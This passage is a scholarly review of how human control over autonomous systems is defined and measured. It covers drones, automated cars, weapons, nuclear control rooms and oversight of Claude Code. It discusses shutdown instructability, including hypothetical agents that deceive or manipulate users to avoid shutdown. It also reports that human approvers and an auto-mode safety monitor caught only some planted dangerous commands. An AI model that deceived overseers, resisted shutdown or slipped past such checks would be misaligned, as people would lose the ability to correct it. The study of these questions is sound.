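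The people who attended the ALFUS meetings chose its axes by consensus. At first only US government staff and their contractors attended, and the measures reflect this by including ammunition and enemy fire among the things that make a mission or its setting more complex. Huang and colleagues say other uses will need other considerations.

Firlej and Taeihagh's types depend on which rules they read. They chose two sectors in which the worst mistakes are irreversible, and their typology has no category for undoing a decision afterwards, although being able to do so is surely a way of determining the outcome. If they had studied bank loans or deleted social media posts, they would probably have found rules on appeals and corrections.

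One way to test a proposed dimension is to find two systems that differ only on that dimension and check whether people can achieve different results with them. The time a person has to veto an action passes this test easily, but the colour of a drone doesn't. The test can rule out dimensions that don't belong, but it can't identify ones nobody has thought of.

### Difficulty and danger

Environmental complexity is a harder case for that test. If the drone delivers to a crowded market instead of an empty field, the supervisor may need 15 seconds to check the picture when she has only 10. Her effective control falls, and the crowd is the cause. A rater who counts the crowd itself as a loss of control can no longer test whether crowds reduce control, because the rating already assumes they do.

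Huang and colleagues reserve "level of autonomy" for the human-independence axis and say that the other two axes provide context. They renamed their central concept "contextual autonomous capability", which accurately describes the three axes together. A robot that crosses a minefield unaided is more capable than one that crosses a lawn unaided, but people may have the same amount of control over both.

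Recent profiles of AI agents have a similar mixture. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) rates how "agentic" a system is by the complexity of its goals and environment, its adaptability and its autonomy. Of these, only autonomy is directly about the human role.

Difficulty can also affect a rating that is supposed to exclude it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy and a Waymo robotaxi a 4. It explains that AlphaGo plays without human oversight and that the Waymo drives without human control. It also mentions that the Waymo copes with complex real-world environments, which seems to be part of the reason for the extra point. Yet the profile already rates goal complexity separately, giving AlphaGo a 2 and the Waymo a 4.

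A function's danger is another separate consideration, which a regulator can use to decide how much human control to require. A mine, for example, needs much stricter control than a toaster because it can kill someone. The regulator would still have to measure how much control there is.

Some dimensions that look like capability do measure control. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* includes an agent's access to information in its "agency" axis, and notes that data protection law can restrict this access. An agent that cannot open the payroll files cannot leak salaries from them, however little supervision it has. Whoever withholds access determines part of what the agent does, as the city did with the airspace over its schools.

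### Overlap and disagreement between raters

Dimensions can be correlated without being redundant. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a doctor still wants both height and weight. Correlation becomes a problem when two dimensions count the same fact by definition.

ALFUS has at least one such case. The human-independence axis includes how much of the plan people write in advance, while the mission-complexity axis includes how much of the mission the vehicle can perform without an advance plan. A vehicle that starts planning its own route could therefore go up on both axes. Huang and colleagues discuss other overlaps, especially between the mission and the environment. For example, a tree in a robot's path is part of the environment, but avoiding the tree is part of the mission. They considered merging the mission and environment axes but kept them separate.

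Overlap between dimensions does the most harm when someone adds up the ratings, because a fact that affects two ratings then counts twice. Even a reader who doesn't add them may treat two high scores as two separate pieces of evidence.

Raters must also agree on what they are scoring. A large robot can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge, while a small robot can cross the bridge but not the ditch, so how complex a rater finds a route with both depends on which robot the rater has in mind. Huang and colleagues leave open whether scores should be relative to a type of vehicle. They also warn that evaluators can interpret an operator's workload differently, and that "low", "medium" and "high" mean little until someone defines them. They suggest counting the operator's mouse clicks or measuring how long the operator can look away from the screen.

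Those counts would make raters more consistent, but they wouldn't show whether a supervisor who never clicks is relaxed or overwhelmed. The Joint Control Framework has a similar problem with its levels. A lever on a control panel is a physical object, but the analyst has to classify it by what it controls. One that sets one vehicle's speed belongs on level 1, and one that sets the balance between two goals belongs on level 4. A lever that slows all the drones to reduce noise could plausibly go on either level.

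Designers of profiles could find such problems with little effort by asking several trained raters to score the same 20 systems independently, then publishing how closely the raters agreed on each dimension. If the raters agreed about who can cancel a landing but not about how complex the mission was, the designers would know to rewrite the definition of mission complexity.

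## Control as conditions to be met: human reasons, traceable responsibility and the power to stop

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what must be true of a system, and of the people around it, for someone to remain answerable for what it does. Designers of profiles, by contrast, begin by rating how much control people have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, is that at least one person behind the system understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition depends on how much anyone operates the system, watches it or approves its actions.

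### Responsibility for actions, with and without machines

Both conditions come from a theory about ordinary human actions. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons in a fair range of situations and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may fail the first condition because her fear keeps her indoors even when she knows she should run outside to help someone, however good the reason is. A brainwashed man may meet the first condition but fail the second, because the reasons he responds to are somebody else's.

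On this theory, people can be responsible without a special freedom from outside causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven like this because handing a decision to a machine then doesn't automatically end human responsibility. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and apply the same two tests to it.

For tracking, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A belief tracks a fact if the person would hold it if it were true and drop it if it were false. A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. They give the example of an image classifier that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background, but would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough to establish tracking. One also has to know what the system would do in other circumstances.

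The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be too impaired to be responsible at the moment of the crash but chose to drink knowing that she would drive. With machines, responsibility can trace back to someone other than the operator. Airline pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the cockpit will let her do her duty, but she has to rely on engineers and mechanics, and if they failed, the responsibility may be theirs.

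Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven called the two conditions necessary for meaningful human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) also treats them as sufficient, because it counts a car that meets both as being under such control.

### A shuttle without a driver and a car with a distracted one

Suppose a driverless shuttle that nobody on board can steer carries visitors around a hospital site. It can't handle cyclists, so its designers gave it a fenced lane. The site manager knows the shuttle's limits and that she will have to answer for any accident. The shuttle plausibly meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves suggest separate lanes, since removing a hard situation can work as well as designing the machine to handle it.

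In March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines this crash and two involving Teslas. The Uber car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact, and with 1.3 seconds left, its software determined that the car had to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the car to alert the operator, who was distracted.

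Calvert and colleagues conclude that the car failed tracking, because it did not act on an obvious reason to brake. The operator failed tracing, because the job required the kind of monitoring that people do badly in Level 2 cars. The designers in the three cases knew what their cars couldn't do, but Calvert and colleagues think the designers hardly saw themselves as responsible, since many companies used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame. Either the car or the driver was always operating the vehicle, so a description of who was driving shows no gap in control.

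A single crash is weak evidence about tracking, though. Calvert and colleagues accept that an accident doesn't necessarily mean a loss of control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system be reliable enough for its purpose. The disabled brakes are better evidence than the crash, because they would have failed to respond in every similar emergency.

To judge whether the designers meet the tracing condition, an evaluator has to decide whether it requires people to accept responsibility or only to be able to recognize it. Under the definition, it is enough that someone "is in the position to understand" that others may blame them, and a company that writes disclaimers surely is. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn that a weapon may be out of control if its commanders don't feel that its actions are theirs.

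### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio made this choice easier to discuss with a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how close they are to a given behaviour. When a car stops at a junction, the driver's intention to brake is very close, her plan to turn left is further away, and her wish to get home is further still. The aims of lawmakers and the value that society places on safety are at the distant end.

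The scale doesn't rank reasons by importance. Calvert and colleagues imagine a driver who wants to ignore a stop sign to get home sooner, and they hope an automated car would stop anyway. The car would then respond less to the driver and more to the people who made the traffic rules. On this scale, that is a transfer of control from one person to others, though on most scales of automation it would look like a loss of human control.

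### Scoring a car with the evaluation cascade

For tracing, the Delft researchers devised a table called the evaluation cascade. It has four aspects, and an evaluator scores each agent on each aspect using a six-point scale. Only the highest score for an aspect counts. The evaluator then works down the table and carries forward the lower of the new score and the one before. In symbols, if A*, B*, C* and D* are the highest scores for the four aspects,

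final score = min(A*, B*, C*, D*).

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report the result for a car that either a person or its automated system can drive.

| Aspect | What the evaluator asks | Score carried forward, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does anyone, or the car's own system, exert operational control? | 5 |
| B | How far is a human involved? | 4 |
| C | Does someone understand the system and have the ability to use it? | 2 |
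| D | Does someone understand their moral responsibility for it? | 2 |

The final score is 2 out of 5 because the weakest aspect, people's understanding of what the car does, sets the limit. The car's makers would have to improve that understanding first, since better steering or an extra button would not raise the score. A focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners suggests that the low score for understanding is realistic. They said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure buyers understand the driver-assistance functions in their cars.

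Like Liu and colleagues' risk tiers, the cascade uses only the order of the scores, but it assumes that a 2 for understanding is as bad as a 2 for responsibility. The scores are also subjective, and another evaluator might score differently.

A more serious problem is that the highest scores can come from different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. They call this a responsibility gap, because no one person meets both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the programmer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, while the commander scores 1 for understanding and 5 for responsibility. If the first two aspects also score 5, the cascade gives the weapon the maximum score of 5.

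The evaluator could fix this by taking each person's lower score on the last two aspects and then using the highest of these. The programmer and the commander would each get 1, so the weapon would also get 1.

### Putting reasons into equations

*A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) presents the first mathematical version of meaningful human control for traffic. In its demonstration, an automated car on a city street gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while taking account of safety and arriving on time.

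A much simpler model than theirs shows what such equations have to settle. Suppose a car chooses the manoeuvre with the highest value of

V = w × safety + (1 − w) × punctuality.

Waiting behind the cyclist scores 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for punctuality, and overtaking at once scores 0.7 and 0.9. The car waits if w, the weight on safety, is above 0.7 and overtakes if it is below. The car responds to both reasons either way, but someone has to choose w, and the cyclist would probably choose a higher value than the passenger.

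Calvert and Mecacci wrote equations only for the variables their case needed. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that many other connections rest on assumptions, and that nobody can yet describe some of them mathematically, such as how society's values affect the risks people accept.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to bring the scattered methods together. He reviews work on weapons, cars and healthcare, and proposes a general framework that arranges people and institutions by their distance from the machine. He finds it striking that one detailed framework for weapons includes no human except the operator. For cars, he distinguishes the deliberate changes that designers and regulators make from the gradual learning that drivers and cars that use AI do on the road.

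The most recent attempt is Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026). Suryana interviewed experts about everyday traffic situations and found that several reasons usually apply at once and that their importance depends on the context. He then put reasons into a form that software can use and added a layer that evaluates a car's possible paths against them. The layer works alongside the car's existing planning and control software, so engineers don't have to design a new controller.

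### Observing reasons

Suryana also tested whether researchers can observe the two conditions. In a driving simulator, behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking in particular encounters but could not show tracing. A driver who grips the wheel, for example, may understand the car's limits or may just be nervous, and researchers have to ask her to find out which. Suryana recommends combining people's own accounts with objective data.

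Asking drivers for their reasons also has problems, because preliminary work by the Delft group found that drivers' intentions don't necessarily match what they do. If a driver says she always leaves cyclists plenty of room but never does, a car that copied her driving would leave them less room than a car that followed her stated reason.

A tester could avoid part of this difficulty by testing the machine with pairs of simulated scenes. In some pairs, only a relevant reason would change, such as a child in the road instead of a plastic bag. In others, only an irrelevant detail would change, such as snow on the verge. A car that tracks relevant reasons should behave differently between the two scenes in the first kind of pair and identically in the second. The two success rates would measure the degree to which the car tracks reasons, which fits Suryana's prediction that nobody will ever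 hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control". But the tester would first need to decide which reasons are relevant.

### Four properties for developers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates tracking and tracing into four properties that developers can work on. One of its two examples is a hiring system in which applicants record answers on video, and software trained on the company's current staff scores their faces, words and voices for traits such as creativity. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The right-hand column below applies each property to that system.

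| Property | What it could mean for the employer |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate | Rule out uses that are possible but wrong, such as scoring the voice of someone with a speech impairment |
| People and AI have appropriate and compatible representations | Check that the recruiter and the software mean the same thing by "creativity" |
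| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Don't blame a recruiter for unfair rejections that she can neither see nor reverse |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Record who chose the training data and the pass mark, and make sure they know they will answer for the results |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the first property a "moral operational design domain", adapting the term for the road and weather conditions in which an automated car can work. They illustrate it with the difference between what a hammer can hit and what it should hit. The property about ability and authority would have ruled out the operator's role in the Uber car.

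Researchers from several disciplines produced the list through structured brainstorming, so it may be incomplete. It also lacks thresholds, so a developer can use it to find faults in a design but not to judge when those faults are small enough.

### The power to stop

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give conditions that are exact enough to prove things about. They consider an AI agent that a person may ask to shut down, such as a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Let H = 0 mean that she asks it to shut down, S = 0 that it does, and U the value of the outcome to her, where 0 is neutral. The agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

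- **Obedience.** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If she asks, it always shuts down, along with any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** She asks whenever, given what she knows, continuing has a lower expected value for her than shutting down. The agent has to behave in a way that keeps this true, so it can't deceive her into letting it continue.
- **Caution.** The expected value of U if the agent shuts down is at least 0. This stops an agent from making itself so indispensable that she dare not switch it off.

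The "do" in the first condition means that the analyst sets the request instead of waiting for the user to make one. A chatbot can therefore be obedient even if its user never asks it to stop. Douer and Meyer's causal share leaves out this influence that the user has but doesn't exercise.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent has an expected value of at least 0 for the person. When she should ask for a shutdown, vigilance means that she asks and obedience means that the agent shuts down. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. So on average she does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would have had an expected value of at least 0 for her.

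They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to "non-obstruction". A non-obstructive agent leaves the person at least as well off as a shutdown would, even if her values and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

The definition gives a yes or no because a small lapse can do any amount of harm. Suppose that half the time letting the agent continue is worth 2 to the user, and half the time it is worth −1,000, while stopping is worth 0. If the user always asks the agent to stop in the bad cases and it always obeys, the expected value is 1. If it ignores 1% of her requests, the expected value falls to 1 − 5 = −4. With lower stakes, the same 1% would hardly matter. We therefore can't tell from a 99% obedience score whether the agent benefits the user on average unless we also know how bad the worst cases are.

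An evaluator could still report the 99%, along with an estimate of the stakes. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to sometimes fall short of perfect vigilance, and they leave the question of how close is safe enough to later research.

An agent can pass the test without being useful, for example by always shutting down. Passing also doesn't rule out all manipulation. An agent that cured cancer could still pass after manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, provided that she was better off overall. The result depends on the person as well as the agent, so the same chatbot might pass with an attentive adult and fail with a tired one.

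Vigilance is the hardest condition to check, because it depends on what is truly good for the person. It also requires constant supervision. Carey and Everitt therefore compare shutdown instructability with "shutdown alignment", in which the agent shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone tells it to.

### When reasons conflict

Shutdown alignment resembles tracking because the agent responds to what matters to the person, not necessarily to her commands. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says, yet works out what she values and shuts down whenever it should. If she wants to be obeyed, she would be better off with no chatbot. A defender of tracking can reply that her wish to be obeyed is a relevant reason, which the chatbot ignores. But then someone has to decide how much that wish counts against her other interests.

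Conflicts between different people's reasons are harder to handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track human reasons, but they don't specify whose. For cars, they suggest the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions that road users share, but possibly not one driver's peculiar reading of them. This is sensible for stop signs, but it helps less when a car is behind a slow cyclist, the passenger is late, the cyclist is nervous, and both overtaking and waiting are legal.

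In their discussion of weapons, much depends on the word "relevant". They argue that autonomous weapons would probably fail tracking because they can't follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. But they say that a commander who knowingly uses such a weapon for an unlawful attack keeps meaningful human control, because the weapon tracks her own bad reasons. Both claims can be true if the relevant person differs between the cases. But then two evaluators who agree on every fact about a weapon could still disagree on whether it meets the condition.

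An evaluator could show this disagreement by scoring tracking separately for each group. A car might respond well to the traffic rules, fairly well to its passenger and badly to cyclists. Suryana's method for choosing a path scores each possible path against the reasons of several people and includes a function for the balance between them. Carey and Everitt's model has only one person with one set of values, so it doesn't settle whether a bus should stop when one passenger presses the button and forty want to continue.

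### Control fixed before deployment

The fenced shuttle had no supervisor, but it could stop for obstacles and was never far from help. Weapons are a harder test of control without supervision. Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons before launch.

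Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone to be directly involved at the moment of attack. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander has to understand what she is launching. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider. It includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law where it is used, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well the people monitoring it have been trained. A procedure can require a commander to consider all this even if she isn't able to.

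Wood (2026) makes the strongest case for control without supervision. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that nobody can recall after launch and that can't tell tanks from bulldozers. Its user can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour and choose which sensor readings count as a tank. Wood calls the weapon "will-extending" if she understands it well enough to foresee its effects, because it then carries out what she decided.

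Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, in which a person hands over her judgement. His main example is software that recommends targets to an officer. An officer who defers to it can approve every strike and still have less control than someone who launched a weapon and walked away. The distinction depends on how people use a machine, so the same software could be will-extending for an officer who checks its recommendations carefully.

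Wood also rejects tracking as a requirement. A thermostat set to 72°F won't adjust for a visiting colleague who will fall ill if the room is cold, but Wood thinks its owner still controls it. If she forgets about the colleague, that is her mistake rather than a lack of control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that they apply tracking to the whole arrangement of people and devices, so the thermostat needn't know about the colleague if its owner can turn it up when he arrives. Wood considers a version in which the owner can change the setting only early in the morning, and says she still has control. But if she learns at noon that the colleague is coming, she can't act on that reason, so she has no control over the afternoon temperature even though she controlled the rule she set that morning.

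The same distinction applies to the weapon. Wood says someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but not where each bullet lands. But what a weapon hits is part of what it does. The user of the anti-tank weapon has a lot of control over the kind of target and the area, but much less over which vehicle it destroys.

On Carey and Everitt's test, the weapon fails obedience as soon as it is out of reach. Wood can answer that a bullet fails too, and few people think that soldiers have no control over their rifles. But a bullet lands within seconds, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours as the facts change. Suppose civilians drive into the target area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one does so within t hours of launch is

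1 − e^(−t/10).

This is about 1% for a weapon that is active for six minutes, but 63% for one that is active for ten hours.

Wood accepts that precautions must grow with time and distance, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. Calvert describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini in which the kind of control required depends on a weapon's mission, its location and how it works. People could confine some weapons to a "box" of conditions set in advance, but would have to supervise others throughout. For the ten-hour weapon, a radio link that let someone call off the attack would restore some control, provided she could also see the civilians arriving.

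## Does human control fall as machine autonomy rises?

To test directly whether human control falls as machine autonomy rises, researchers would give people machines with different degrees of autonomy, plant mistakes in the machines' actions, and count how many the people stop. Researchers have seldom done this. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually measure how well people cope when automation breaks down. AI companies usually count how often users approve or interrupt an agent.

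### Eighteen experiments, mostly with students

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more within one stage of the task, took over more stages, or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information. They could not rank a machine that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the experiments required this comparison.

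For each experiment, they compared the order of the systems by automation with their order by some result, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is −1 if every step up in automation makes people worse at coping with a failure, and 0 if automation makes no difference.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
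|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Operators' ratings of their own workload | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a pattern in which more automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They would expect a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid to work faster and more accurately than one with a simpler aid, but to do worse than that surgeon when the aid makes an error.

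The averages show how consistently the results went in one direction, but not how large the effects were. A tau of −0.34 could come from operators who were a second slower after a breakdown or from operators who crashed. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers could only use rankings.

The trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to helping choose an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But this is too little evidence to support a design rule, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of the three also worked on the meta-analysis.

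Being able to take over by hand is part of effective control, because a person who can't do the job without the machine can hardly risk switching it off. But stopping a machine's mistake is a different ability. A supervisor might reliably cancel a drone's bad landings without being able to fly the drone. So the meta-analysis supports the view that one component of control, the ability to take over by hand, tends to fall as autonomy rises when little else about the system changes.

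### Nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, who had at most a few hours of training. One of the other four used military personnel working outside their speciality. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that automation affected it. Only one, which used air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it also found no effect.

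*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. During the test, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. The crews' awareness rose with automation, but automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how well they handled the failure.

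Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the simulator, the plant failed while the computer support kept working, and a crew whose support still works has no obvious reason to do worse. This seems right as a defence of the lumberjack effect, but the result is still relevant to human control because the plant is what a crew most needs to control. The crews with more automation seem to have dealt with the stuck valve about as well as the others, although with only eight crews per condition, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

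The evidence that awareness rose is weaker. Jamieson and Skraaning measured whether operators knew which readings were important, and Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), also reports that the rise was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). The operators' own ratings showed a clearer trend in the opposite direction, as they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance did not fall as that feeling grew.

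The slides describe three more simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures, but judging by the statistics, only about six people took part. In another, from 2009, automation ran a plant from a cold start to half power. Analysts judged that the operators were probably out of the loop in 17 of 144 observations. After experts examined those 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study did not include a less automated condition for comparison.

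The oldest study, from 1998, is a problem for anyone testing the inverse relation. Experts classified six realistic scenarios by degree of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from the simulator's records. They counted how often automatic controllers, protections and programs acted, added up how long they ran, and tried subtracting the operators' manual work. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. Unless researchers can tell which of two control-room situations is more automated, they can't check whether people have less control in that one.

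*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), a set of slides summarising Kaber's position, responds to such difficulties by calling for more detailed descriptions of how people respond to each level of automation, in both normal and abnormal conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone will ever collect enough data for that. They mention several airlines that wrote policies around explicit levels and then dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that fit no single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone there found the levels useful.

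Kaber would keep the levels until something better exists. Jamieson and Skraaning think this discourages people from looking for a replacement. They are more convincing about prediction, since a model that works mainly for students in a laboratory is a poor guide to a reactor. But a few small studies that found no effect can't show that experts are unaffected, and Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the question as open for complex workplaces. Research on driving is also unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, report that some studies found unsuitable workload under partial automation, while others found workload similar to that of manual driving.

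Better displays might let people keep control as automation increases. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when the automation ran individual components, but could not repeat the result with automation that carried out procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

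### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, also sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Claude's public programming interface. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could turn on full auto-approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

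People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Experienced users gave the agent more autonomy and also interrupted it more, which looks like evidence against the claim that human control falls as autonomy rises. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But a new user who rejects a bad command when the agent asks has also exercised control, without interrupting. If approvals and rejections counted as interventions, new users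 would almost certainly intervene more than experienced ones.

The experienced users may also differ from the new ones in other ways. Anthropic suggests that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The comparison covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the mid-February report had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

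Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An intervention rate can fall because people have less to correct, so this drop is not evidence that the staff lost any power over the agent.

Data from the public interface fit the inverse relation better. Anthropic looked at tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a command. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. But complexity is only a rough stand-in for autonomy, and Claude classified both the complexity and the involvement. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude's classifications of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Both percentages are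 therefore upper limits on the involvement Anthropic could see. They leave out any later review by customers in software Anthropic couldn't see.

Some human control depends on the agent's own behaviour. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions let users make decisions without watching every step, but only the decisions the agent recognises as worth asking about. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

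### Who makes the decisions

In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic also tried to measure who decides what in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by some 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

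These figures show that people can keep most of one kind of decision while giving up most of another, which is consistent with Shneiderman's two axes. They can't refute the inverse relation between human control and machine autonomy, because the user's share and Claude's share always add up to 100%, as Yanco and Drury's percentages do.

Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took per user prompt. Claude took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. These results were less predictable, but they fit the inverse relation, since Claude did more on its own where users decided less.

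If control means getting the intended result, experts had more of it than novices, even though Claude did more per prompt for them. Claude took about five actions per prompt for novices at a task and 12 for experts. In a comparison of similar sessions, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

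The extra actions probably didn't cause the extra success, though. An expert can give a longer assignment because she knows what to ask for. The same kind of model rated both expertise and success, and it rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons could therefore make its user look more expert.

### Interruptions per turn or per action

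The number of actions per prompt also affects how to read the interruption rates from February. The conversion is simple:

interruptions per action = interruptions per turn / actions per turn.

Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns and each turn has five actions. That is one interruption per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and each turn has 12 actions, that is one per 133 actions. Experienced users would then interrupt 80% more often per turn but 25% less often per action.

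This is only an illustration because the two studies sorted people differently. In February, Anthropic grouped users by how many sessions they had completed. In June, it rated their expertise at the task, so a programmer with 1,000 sessions could be a novice in a language she had never used. Nobody has published both interruptions and actions for the same groups.

The better denominator depends on the purpose. The rate per action seems more relevant if each action could delete a database, but the rate per turn may be good enough if the actions matter only through the finished program. Counting by time could give a third answer, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

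The most informative denominator for measuring effective control is the number of mistakes worth stopping. The experienced user interrupts once per 133 actions. If her agent makes one such mistake in every 400 actions, she could stop all of them and still interrupt for other reasons. If it makes one in every 50, she can stop at most 38% of them, and the logs are consistent with either error rate.

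### What people approve

The share of requests that users approve is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%, and Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. This fits the finding that people keep most of the planning decisions. Users may pay more attention to plans, or plans may need changing more often, and the rejection rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

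Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

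The same commands also went to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have let through, so the two checks together would have blocked just under 90%.

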